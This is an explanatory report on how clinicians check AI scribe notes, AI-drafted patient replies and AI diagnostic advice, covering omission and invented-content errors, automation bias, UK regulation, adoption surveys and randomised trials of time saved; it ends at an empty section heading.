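# How clinicians respond to AI tools they are asked to verify

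## What are clinicians asked to check, and how does the checking work?

An AI scribe, which UK bodies call ambient voice technology, is software that records a consultation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note. It works from the ordinary conversation, whereas older software needed the doctor to dictate the note. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) turns the transcript into a note with the usual medical headings. Hospitals and general practices in many countries have adopted these tools, generally on the condition that a licensed professional checks each draft before it enters the patient's record.

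Clinicians also check AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and AI advice on diagnosis or treatment. The work differs a good deal by type of output, mostly because of what is available to compare it with.

### One consultation, from microphone to record

In an invented case, a man of 61 sees his general practitioner about a cough. He mentions in passing that he stopped his blood pressure tablets two weeks ago because they made him dizzy. The doctor listens to his chest, hears nothing abnormal and moves on without comment.

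In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) observed clinicians using the scribe in the English Midlands. The clinicians greeted the patient, asked permission to record, started the recording and mostly did not type. At OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, the microphone is a smartphone used only for this purpose (Meijer and de Jong, 2026, *Transforming Cardiology with AI*).

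Information can already be lost at this stage. The doctor never mentioned the clear chest aloud, so no later stage can use it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) lists gestures and unvoiced reasoning as other information lost this way, and *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and colleagues, 2025) adds body language and visible distress. Clinicians who know about this start to narrate. One of 30 users of a scribe in California interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described saying out loud where a rash was whenever a patient pointed at it. A GP in the Midlands study talked "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt a bit robotic doing it. Researchers have also tried recording video as well as sound. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026),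 a scribe with both left out 10 of 2,160 items in simulated medication histories and got another 36 wrong.

Speech recognition then converts the sound into text and labels who spoke. The OLVG cardiologists saw *pantoprazole*, a stomach drug, transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and *nebivolol*, a heart drug, as a sentence meaning that the patient reported no fun. Anyone who reads those lines will catch the errors. Wrong numbers look less strange. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe a system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Speaker labels can also be wrong, so that a doctor's question is recorded as the patient's statement. In one case that clinicians described to Guo and colleagues, a spouse's transplant became part of the patient's own history.

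Many transcript errors never reach the note. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five digital scribes. The four that produced a transcript made an average of 13.9 potentially important errors per case, and 19.5% of those errors reached the note. The language model seems to correct or drop the rest, but a clinician who reads only the finished draft can't tell which words it corrected.

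The model mainly selects, condenses and arranges information. At OLVG, the result appears in the patient's chart 15 to 60 seconds after the recording uploads. In the invented case, the draft doesn't mention the tablets the man stopped taking. This is an **omission**, meaning that something important that someone said or did is missing from the draft. (The chest finding is also missing, but it was lost at the microphone.) The draft also includes "no leg swelling", although nobody looked at his legs or asked about them. This is **invented content**, a statement that nothing in the consultation supports. Much of the literature calls it hallucination.

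AI scribes can invent whole sections of a note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes. Two of the products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still included an examination section describing the rash. Smaller distortions include turning a clinician's "possibly" into a definite diagnosis and keeping the patient's first version of a story after the patient has corrected it.

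The next step is **review**, in which the clinician reads the draft, compares it with what they know, and corrects it before use. At this step the GP deletes the leg swelling and types in the stopped tablets and the clear chest. The Midlands clinicians constantly made such additions, including drug doses, missing history and details that nobody says aloud, such as prescription numbers.

Review can also fail through **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, the draft might give the dose of the man's tablets as 10 milligrams while the medication list open on the same screen has 5, and the GP might leave the 10 uncorrected. The cardiologists Meijer and de Jong noticed that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, a habit that invites automation bias. They found the same habit unsafe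 with AI drafts, because the mistakes are ones that readers don't expect and easily overlook.

**Sign-off** is when the professional accepts the draft into the official record and takes responsibility for it. The GP clicks "accept", and the note is then in her name. If the scribe is connected to the record system, the text transfers automatically. Otherwise, someone copies and pastes it, and O'Kane and colleagues list pasting into the wrong patient's record among the risks.

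After that the note goes to people who were not in the room. Secretaries use it to write letters and referrals, and billing staff read it. A neurosurgeon told Guo and colleagues that insurers want to see a set number of weeks of physical therapy in the history before they approve an operation. Other software may also process the note. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) describes one AI summary of a patient's chart that changed a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". None of these later readers can tell from the note whether an examination was invented, though a patient who reads it could, having been there.

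### What the draft can be compared with

Clinicians' memory of the visit is the only thing they can always check a note against, and it is best straight afterwards. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* accordingly asks users to check within a period that allows a meaningful review. AI notes may also be less useful for jogging that memory. A few clinicians in the Midlands study found that AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not remind them of the earlier consultation.

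Some products let clinicians check the note against a transcript, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask whether a product does. One of the five scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested offered only an edited summary instead of a transcript. With a transcript, a clinician can catch the missing tablets and the invented leg swelling, but not a misheard drug name, because the transcript contains the same mistake. Checking the drug name requires the audio, and most clinics could not spare another ten minutes per patient to replay a ten-minute consultation.

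OLVG deletes the recordings after a week. NHS England allows organisations to delete both the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool. After that, the signed note may be the only account of what happened. Even a recording that is kept does not capture a chest examination the doctor carried out in silence.

### Replies and advice

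A draft reply to a patient's message is written without a consultation. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the draft reply is yes. The clinician can read her question but may not have seen her for a year. Checking the reply means opening her chart, finding the kidney disease, and knowing that ibuprofen is risky for people with it. Nearly all the evidence is in writing, which is an advantage over the consultation note, but the clinician has to look for it. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which 7.1% of AI replies to patient messages carried a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and 0.6% a risk of death.

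Advice on diagnosis or treatment is harder to check than a consultation note. Clinicians can check a note against what they saw and heard in the consultation, but they have to check a suggested diagnosis against their own judgement, and they may want advice because they are unsure of that judgement.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists worked on 107 cases with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and recorded hallucinations in eight. Some were imaging findings that did not appear in the source reports, which anyone can confirm by opening the report. Others were diagnoses that contradicted the cardiologist's own opinion. Calling those hallucinations assumes that the cardiologist was right, and rereading the file may not settle the question. So a clinician who accepts an AI-written note she knows is wrong has clearly made a mistake, but one who defers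 to the AI on a diagnosis may have been right to. When checking advice, clinicians can err by accepting a wrong suggestion or by rejecting a correct one, which also harms the patient.

### Licences, records and rules for products

Doctors, nurses and dentists practise under a licence or registration that a regulator can restrict or take away. They also have a duty to keep proper records, and official guidance makes checking the scribe's output part of that duty. O'Kane and colleagues note that regulatory and professional bodies require records to be clear, concise and contemporaneous, and UK data protection law also requires personal data to be correct, not misleading and up to date.

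In law, a medical device is a product whose intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosis or treatment, and its maker must meet safety rules before selling it. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies this definition to scribes. Software that only summarises a conversation for a clinician to review and correct is not a medical device, so these rules don't cover it. The same software becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. A scribe with an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses is a device even if the maker adds a disclaimer, and so is one that files its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's involvement.

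Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose, but in all five of the MHRA's examples of products outside device law, a clinician reviews the output. Suppliers to the NHS must still meet a separate clinical safety standard, but an ordinary scribe has no device regulation to back up the clinician's check. However, according to one passage in NHS England's guidance to buyers, summarising with generative AI would probably make a product a device, which is hard to reconcile with the MHRA's examples.

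### Why a missing line is harder to notice than a false one

Each line of a draft prompts the reader to check it. When the GP reads "No leg swelling", she can ask herself whether anybody looked at the legs, but nothing on the page reminds her of the missing sentence about the blood pressure tablets. To find that omission, she has to start from her memory of the visit and some idea of what a complete note would contain, then check the page. Anderson and colleagues note that correcting an omission requires both recognising that something is missing and recalling what it was.

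Psychologists have described the same difficulty outside medicine. Our senses register what is present, but we have to infer that something is absent from the expectation that we would have noticed it. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* (2021) reviews evidence that this inference takes more effort even in very simple tasks, where people respond more slowly to the absence of a faint stimulus than to its presence. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022) call the failure to notice missing information "omission neglect". Their own experiments studied people choosing consumer products, so the findings may not apply to clinicians.

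A good medical note leaves out most of the conversation, so the reader has to decide whether a gap is an error or sensible editing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes on the same cases by hand, and 21 of those 36 notes lacked the same item, so perhaps the gaps were not very important. The audit also found one piece of invented content, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the idea that clinicians notice false statements that contradict what they remember. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* most often found omissions of normal findings, symptoms the patient reported, and social circumstances, which are less noticeable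 because a note reads well without them.

AI checkers detect added or altered statements much more reliably than omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues gave language models a transcript with either a correct note or a copy containing one deliberate error, and measured how reliably the models scored the flawed copy lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved, but only partly, when the procedure was to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note.

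Clinicians may not be equally lopsided. Fox and colleagues point to an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI drafts and found that physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. But those drafts were replies to patients' messages, and the physicians had no consultation of their own to remember. A doctor may well find a false statement about a visit she conducted herself easier to spot than any of the errors in that experiment.

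## Why do clinicians want these tools, and how far do they say they trust them?

In surveys, clinicians say they want AI scribes mainly because records take up so much of the working day, and often part of the evening. Many of them also say they don't trust the drafts to be accurate. These answers are compatible because correcting an unreliable draft can still take less time than writing a note.

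### How much time records take

**Documentation burden** is the time and effort clinicians spend writing and maintaining records. Researchers measure it by analyzing record-system logs, following clinicians with a stopwatch, or asking them. Results vary widely, partly because the methods count different work.

The best-known American figures on how physicians spend their time are about ten years old. They come from a time-and-motion study by Sinsky and colleagues, cited in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, which found that physicians spent 49.2% of their time on the record system and desk work and 27.0% face to face with patients. They spent another one to two hours at the computer each night. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observers watched 23 clinicians in the US veterans' health service through 211 visits. Work on the record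 took up 35% of the average in-person visit, but this ranged from nearly 20% for one clinician to over 50% for another.

Logs from electronic record systems cover far more clinicians than an observer can follow. According to *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*, US cancer specialists' time in the record system rose from 400 to 465 minutes a week over those years, and their time in it outside work rose from 189 to 212 minutes. *Well, How Did We Get Here?*, a review of paediatric endocrinology, cites log data in which paediatricians spent 6.4 hours in the system for every eight-hour clinic day. About 35% of that time fell after hours or on unscheduled days, and doctors also use the system while the patient is in the room, so they had more than the remaining 1.6 hours for patients.

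Total time in the record system includes time spent reading test results and answering messages, which a scribe does little to reduce. **Time in notes**, the minutes of note-writing that the system logs, is a closer measure of what a scribe could save. At the two American academic centres in *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity*, time in notes was 15% and 22% higher after the start of the Covid pandemic than before, for the same amount of clinic time.

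Even the time doctors spend on notes doesn't measure how much effort the notes take. In 2021 the US agency that runs Medicare stopped basing doctors' billing levels on how fully they wrote up the history and examination. Logged time on notes fell only slightly, but *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* suggests that writing them may still have become less of a strain.

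*Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* reports a stopwatch study of 137 UK resident doctors, who are qualified but still in training. They spent 73.0% of their time away from patients and 17.9% with them. The study's title describes this as four hours of "admin" for every hour with patients, which overstates the admin because the time away from patients included work that only a doctor can do. Doctors with electronic records spent 44.1% of their time on tasks that involved neither a patient nor a doctor's skills, compared with 37.3% for those who worked on paper, so electronic records did not obviously help.

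It is less clear how much time nurses spend on documentation. The American nurses in *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* estimated that it took between 10% and 50% of a shift, and many thought this was about right. According to the logs, nurses spent 31% of a 12-hour shift in flowsheets, the grids where they enter observations. A time-and-motion study in Wales put documentation at only 10.6%, but *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* explains that the study counted some documentation under other headings, such as handover. If nurses do much of their recording in grids, it is less obvious what they would gain from a tool that turns conversation into prose.

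### Does record-keeping cause burnout?

Clinicians who do more charting outside working hours report more burnout. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Use on Cognitive Load and Burnout* describes a survey of over 25,000 respondents. After adjustment for other differences, physicians who spent five hours a week or less on after-hours charting were twice as likely to report lower burnout as those who spent six or more. Shah, De Arrigunaga and colleagues (2024), in *Cumulated time to chart closure*, also found an association with burnout using a measure drawn from electronic health record logs, so the evidence doesn't rest only on clinicians' estimates of their own hours.

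None of this shows that charting causes burnout, though researchers sometimes write as if it does. An exhausted doctor may write more slowly and take more notes home. A badly run clinic could cause both late charting and burnout. In the large survey, physicians who thought their organisation had handled its record system well were twice as likely to report lower burnout. A better test would relieve some clinicians of charting and not others, which is roughly what trials of AI scribes do.

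Doctors expect AI to relieve them of some paperwork. Doximity, an American online network for doctors that has its own AI tools, surveyed 3,151 US physicians in two waves between March 2025 and January 2026. If AI cut their paperwork, 75% said they would like to use the saved hours for personal time, and 19% said they would like to take on new patients.

### How many clinicians use AI scribes?

The often-repeated figure that 40% of UK GPs use AI scribes comes from *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026). Three other surveys suggest much lower use: *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026), *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), and *How are GPs using AI?* (Nuffield Trust, with the Royal College of General Practitioners).

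| Survey | Fieldwork | GPs | Recruitment | Share using AI for notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuffield Trust | 2025 | 2,108 | The Royal College's annual survey | About 16% (any AI tool) |
| Blease and colleagues, on scribes | August 2025 | 1,003 | Emails and adverts from Doctors.net.uk, a network for UK doctors | 14% |
| Derksen and colleagues | September to October 2025 | 598 | A market research company, which paid £20 | 40% |
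| Blease and colleagues, on generative AI | January 2026 | 1,004 | Doctors.net.uk, with a £7.50 voucher | 21% (notes in real time) |

The Nuffield figure is a calculation: 28% of the GPs used AI at work, and 57% of those used it for documentation.

Real growth can't explain a jump from 14% to 40% in about a month. Derksen and colleagues' sample had too many men and too many young doctors, but reweighting it by sex and role raised the figure slightly, to 43%. One of the patient representatives advising the study worried that GPs had answered because they liked scribes, which weighting can't correct for. The Doctors.net.uk surveys have a similar weakness. In August 2025, 601 of the 2,855 GPs who received an email (21%) completed the survey. Another 402 came through an advert on the homepage, but nobody knows how many saw it and didn't respond. The researchers could not calculate a conventional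 response rate for January 2026.

The level is uncertain, but an estimate of about a fifth of UK GPs at the start of 2026 fits more of the evidence than two fifths. The trend is clearer because Blease and her colleagues have asked GPs about generative AI on the same website each year. The share using it for clinical work rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025 and 52% in January 2026.

GPs can choose from many AI scribes. Derksen and colleagues' respondents, most of whom worked in England, named 34 products, and just over half of current users had Heidi Health. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports that a search in November 2025 found 118 products on the market, 46 of them clearly available to UK or NHS users. NHS England launched a national registry with 19 suppliers on 16 January 2026, which it announced in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). By 8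 October, its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. Suppliers certify themselves, and each local NHS organisation remains responsible for its own checks. Two representatives of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called the launch an "impulsive rollout" of products that nobody had evaluated in a busy clinic, according to The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes*.

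The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 and found that 72% used AI for at least one task. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81% using AI professionally, but the detailed results describe this as "awareness or use", and it includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. Only 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity found similar use of voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, at 29% in its latest wave, up from 20% less than a year before. Both surveys found far more interest than use, with 79% of Doximity's respondents interested in these voice-based tools.

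Figures for nurses mostly cover AI in general. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells clinical software, found that 18% of nurses never used AI at work in 2026, down from 34% a year earlier (*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*). The share fell further among doctors, from 43% to 9%.

### Who chose the tool?

Most early use of generative AI in UK general practice was the doctors' own idea. Blease and her colleagues' survey, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2025), included 249 GPs who used it for clinical tasks. Of these, 85% said their employer had not encouraged it, 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 95% had received no professional training in using it. Blease said doctors were using the tools because they help, "not because anyone told them to" (Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative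 AI in Clinical Practice* (2025)).

Scribes spread in a similar way. In Derksen and colleagues' survey, 63% of current users said they chose their scribe because a colleague recommended it, and 26% because their practice had commissioned it (they could give several reasons). Only 12.5% of former users had used a scribe commissioned by their practice, so employers may now be making more of these choices. Across all AI tools, the Nuffield Trust found that 13% of GPs used tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both.

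The pressure from above has since grown. The NHS's planning framework directs organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". It is unclear how many clinicians now use a scribe they would rather do without. In the AMA survey of American doctors, 55% wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI and another 30% wanted to be responsible for adopting it.

Some clinicians choose tools that nobody has approved. In June 2025 NHS England told staff to stop using scribes that did not meet its standards. In the January 2026 survey by Blease and colleagues, ChatGPT was the most common tool, with 351 of the 1,004 GPs using it in clinical practice, ahead of Heidi Health with 242. The researchers describe "shadow systems", in which clinicians manage their workload with consumer tools before their employers have endorsed any. The figures give only a rough idea of how common unapproved use is, because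 the researchers did not check which products respondents were allowed to use. Local policies differ, so some of those GPs may well have had permission.

A conscientious doctor may also struggle to find out whether a product is compliant. Of the 118 scribes in the November 2025 search, nine claimed to be registered medical devices, but the researchers could find only six of those on the official register. Doctors do seem to consider tools from outside their institution riskier. Among the AMA's respondents, 71% were concerned about patient privacy with these tools, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided.

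Clinicians can also use an approved product for unapproved work. Of the 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues what they did with their scribe, 20 mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses. A product's approval for note-taking is not much reassurance about that use.

### Who declines, and who stops?

In August 2025, 46% of the GPs in the Doctors.net.uk survey neither used a scribe nor planned to. Derksen and colleagues found much less resistance. Only 30 of their 222 respondents who had never used a scribe ruled it out, which is another hint that their panel over-represented enthusiasts.

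Clinicians who decline to use AI tools worry about the same things as those who use them. In the Nuffield survey, 89% of GPs who did not use AI were concerned about professional liability, as were 80% of those who did. For clinical errors, the figures were 83% and about 70%. Most users have these concerns and use AI anyway, so the concerns can't be the whole reason that others refuse.

Some clinicians object to the note itself. One GP told Blease and colleagues that AI makes every consultation look the same, and another said it misses the uncertainty of general practice. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, which summarises a review of 27 articles, mentions the same trouble with recall as the Midlands study, as well as clinicians who did not recognise their own notes. Writing helps some doctors to think, and they lose that help when a scribe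 writes for them. An intensive care doctor in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* would use a scribe if its summaries needed little editing, but otherwise probably wouldn't. A nurse in the same study expected a scribe to help the doctors because their notes had too much copying and pasting.

Clinicians often stop using AI scribes, but usually without rejecting them. Derksen and colleagues found 136 past users and 240 current ones. The main reasons for stopping were a lack of support from the practice (32%), medicolegal worries (28%) and the scribe no longer being available (18%). Only 10% saw too little benefit, and 9% stopped because of an official request. About two thirds of past users meant to use a scribe again, and only eight did not. One GP in the August survey was so unhappy at losing the tool that he expected "to have to quit working as a GP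 in the NHS". He also wrote that it was "great but needs vigilant monitoring to correct errors".

Trainees have less control over which tools they use. In Derksen and colleagues' survey, 52% of GP trainees had ever used a scribe, compared with 70% of partners, the GPs who own and run practices. The gap disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics, such as the number of clinics they worked. Reluctance to use AI probably doesn't explain the gap, because 67% of GPs aged 35 or under used generative AI in January 2026, the highest share of any age group.

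### Why want a tool you don't fully trust?

In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, Marquis, Kopp and colleagues (2026) asked doctors whether they preferred working with an AI scribe and whether they trusted its notes. Their physician group, which covers four American emergency departments, randomly allocated 16 licences for the scribe, DAX Copilot, among doctors who had volunteered. After several months, 14 of the 16 answered a survey. Six (42.9%) said they could trust the scribe's notes to be accurate, but ten preferred using it to writing notes without it. At least four doctors therefore preferred the scribe without saying they could trust its notes.

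The 42.9% comes from only 14 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 69%. The high response rate doesn't make the sample much more representative, because the doctors had all asked for the tool. Relying on volunteers is a problem throughout this literature. A study at two US health systems reported large falls in burnout, but its final surveys had response rates of 22% and 11%, and its authors thought the results probably reflected more enthusiastic users (Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology*). Surveys of current users also miss everyone who has stopped using the tool. Blease and colleagues asked only the 141 current users in their August sample about the benefits, and 80% of them said that documentation took less time.

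Such surveys are poor evidence of how many clinicians like scribes, but better evidence that distrust is real. If volunteers lean towards enthusiasm, they are unlikely to exaggerate their doubts. Even an unrepresentative survey can show that clinicians may prefer to use a tool without fully trusting it, if it asks the same person about both.

Clinicians can want a tool they don't fully trust, partly because the alternative to correcting a flawed draft is writing the note from scratch. Blease and colleagues suggest that GPs save time by editing a structured summary instead of composing one, which would explain why users reported both frequent corrections and quicker documentation. Suppose a note takes six minutes to write, and a draft takes two to read and one to correct. The doctor saves three minutes even if every draft contains a mistake. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient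 Documentation* (Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasoning among ten first-year doctors in Ireland who tried a scribe on simulated ward rounds. One said that checking the notes creates another job but would still be quicker than writing them all. Another preferred a few typos to an illegible handwritten note.

Clinicians also want more than accuracy. A senior GP quoted in RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* valued the AI scribe for taking away "the cognitive burden in your day" and saving about an hour of admin. Others like being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. Of the eight emergency physicians who had regularly worked with human scribes, six trusted the human's notes, but four preferred the AI.

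Trust also depends on the part of the note. Only three of 13 emergency physicians found the scribe helpful for the physical examination, much of which happens in silence. One complained that most of his department's patients can't give a clear history, so the draft needs a lot of editing. He thought it would be good enough for someone who only needed to fill in a box for billing.

The survey question is ambiguous. A doctor who says she can't trust the notes to be accurate may mean that they are often wrong, or only that she wouldn't sign one unread. Her employer asks her to read each note before signing it, so a low trust score isn't necessarily bad news.

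Clinicians who distrust a tool have to spend time checking it. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most of the physicians described a "trust but verify" approach, and several said that careful review reduced the time the tool saved. A clinician can save more time by checking less. Some of those interviewed admitted that they probably trusted the scribe more than they should, and one assumed that it was accurate in languages the physician did not speak.

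## How much time and strain do AI scribes save?

In the best studies, an AI scribe saves a clinician between a few minutes and half an hour of note-writing on a full clinic day. Clinicians report more relief than the time saved would explain. Part of the gap comes from which clinicians answer the surveys, but some of the relief is probably real, because doctors in one trial felt less exhausted with a scribe that saved them almost no time.

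### The randomised trials

Most studies of AI scribes follow clinicians who asked for one, and these clinicians may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect how long their notes take. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the tool by chance.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or usual care. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and its main outcome was time in notes. With Nabla, this fell by 9.5% compared with usual care, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well) from 1.8% to 17.2%. With DAX, it fell by 1.7%, but the interval ran from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise, so the trial doesn't show whether DAX saved any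 time.

Even Nabla saved only about 23 seconds per note compared with usual care, or just under eight minutes over 20 patients. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors in the Nabla group took an average of 4 minutes 30 seconds per note before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a fall of 41 seconds. The usual-care group, which had no scribe, also got faster, by 18 seconds. Many studies of AI scribes only compare users with their earlier selves, which here would have put the saving at 41 seconds.

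The averages also include the notes that doctors wrote without the scribe. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla made no difference to the other notes, it saved about 78 seconds on each note it drafted. A doctor who used it for every patient might save less per note, because the doctors in the trial presumably chose the visits that suited it.

There is only weak evidence that Nabla saves more time than the other scribe. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two directly and reports 7.8% less time in notes with Nabla, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%. Doctors noticed important inaccuracies about equally often with both. The doctors joined the trial after a referral from their managers or a departmental email, so they may not be typical of UCLA's doctors, although randomisation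 made the three groups comparable with each other.

The other main trial took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, from August 2024 to March 2025. Afshar, Baumann and colleagues randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves of 22, which received Abridge's scribe one after another. Clinicians still waiting for the scribe served as the comparison group. This stepped-wedge design appeals to hospitals because every clinician eventually gets the tool.

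The Wisconsin trial's main outcomes were about well-being. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, too little to count as a meaningful improvement. Clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes). They used the scribe for 38% of their notes, somewhat more often than the UCLA doctors did.

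Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result depended on a few extreme days and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* nevertheless announced a saving of 30 minutes a day in documentation time, which matches the after-hours figure rather than the 22 minutes for notes. In the same press release, the health system's chief medical information officer said that a trial like this "provides indisputable data". That claim is too strong for a trial of 66 clinicians at one health system, all of whom knew when they had the scribe.

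Trials published in 2026 have added little so far. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* mentions a randomised crossover trial, in which clinicians used two scribes in turn. Burnout and note time both fell. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists a crossover trial by Webb and colleagues that compared DAX with Abridge in an emergency department, but only 18 clinicians completed both phases. This design is also better suited to comparing two scribes than to testing whether either is better than none.

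### What the logs show across whole health systems

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe with 6,772 colleagues who did not. They worked at five American academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The products were Ambience, DAX Copilot and Abridge. At four of the five systems, clinicians decided for themselves whether to have a scribe, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers therefore compared the change in each group over the same months, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between them, such as one group always having written faster.

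On this measure, access to a scribe reduced documentation time by 16.0 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), or about 10%. Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes (9.1 to 17.7), or about 3%. The method can't rule out that something else changed for the scribe group at about the same time. For example, a doctor who signs up for a scribe may also be trying other ways to keep up with her notes.

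In the raw averages, documentation time fell by about seven minutes among clinicians who got a scribe and rose by about seven minutes among those who did not. The first figure understates the fall because it includes months before some of those clinicians had access. The comparison group got slower here but faster at UCLA. In either case, a clinician who looked only at her own logs would misjudge the scribe's effect.

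The time saved varied a lot by type of clinician. Documentation time fell by 26.9 minutes in primary care, 12.5 minutes in the medical specialties and 7.0 minutes in surgery. Rotenstein called the primary care figure "actually a big deal", according to TechTarget. Resident doctors saved 94.4 minutes, but only 37 residents had a scribe, and before using it they spent over six hours on documentation for every eight scheduled hours.

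Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes for everyone else who had access. Rotenstein and colleagues report that only about 32% of clinicians with access used it that often, but this figure counts 452 clinicians whose use was unknown as light users. Among the 1,357 whose use was recorded, 577 (43%) used it that often. Rotenstein and colleagues take the low use as a reason to offer more training and support. More training might help, but clinicians who find that a scribe saves them time will use it more, so the light users might not save 27 minutes even if they used it more often.

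In one emergency department described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, doctors used the AI scribe DAX for 976 of 8,740 eligible patients, and the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of those. On-shift documentation took 2 minutes 45 seconds with the scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds without it, but doctors tended to use it for less urgent cases, which probably need shorter notes. In another department covered by the same review, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, so hospitals that replace human scribes with AI may increase the time their doctors spend on notes.

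Rotenstein and colleagues found little change in work outside working hours. It fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, from about three and a half hours, with an interval from a 6.8-minute fall to a 0.5-minute rise. Some of their alternative analyses found a significant fall. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients much as doctors do, saved 19.7 minutes, while fully trained doctors saved nothing.

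*Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours record work at another American health system fell by "up to 16.6%". That figure is the best result rather than the average, so it is compatible with Rotenstein and colleagues' more modest finding. At Jefferson, too, nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained more than doctors, saving two and a half times as much time each day. Primary care clinicians in Massachusetts also did less after-hours work under a programme described in I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025). But that programme combined AI drafts with a remote human scribe, so the result is weak evidence of what the software would have saved alone.

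### Do the saved minutes include checking?

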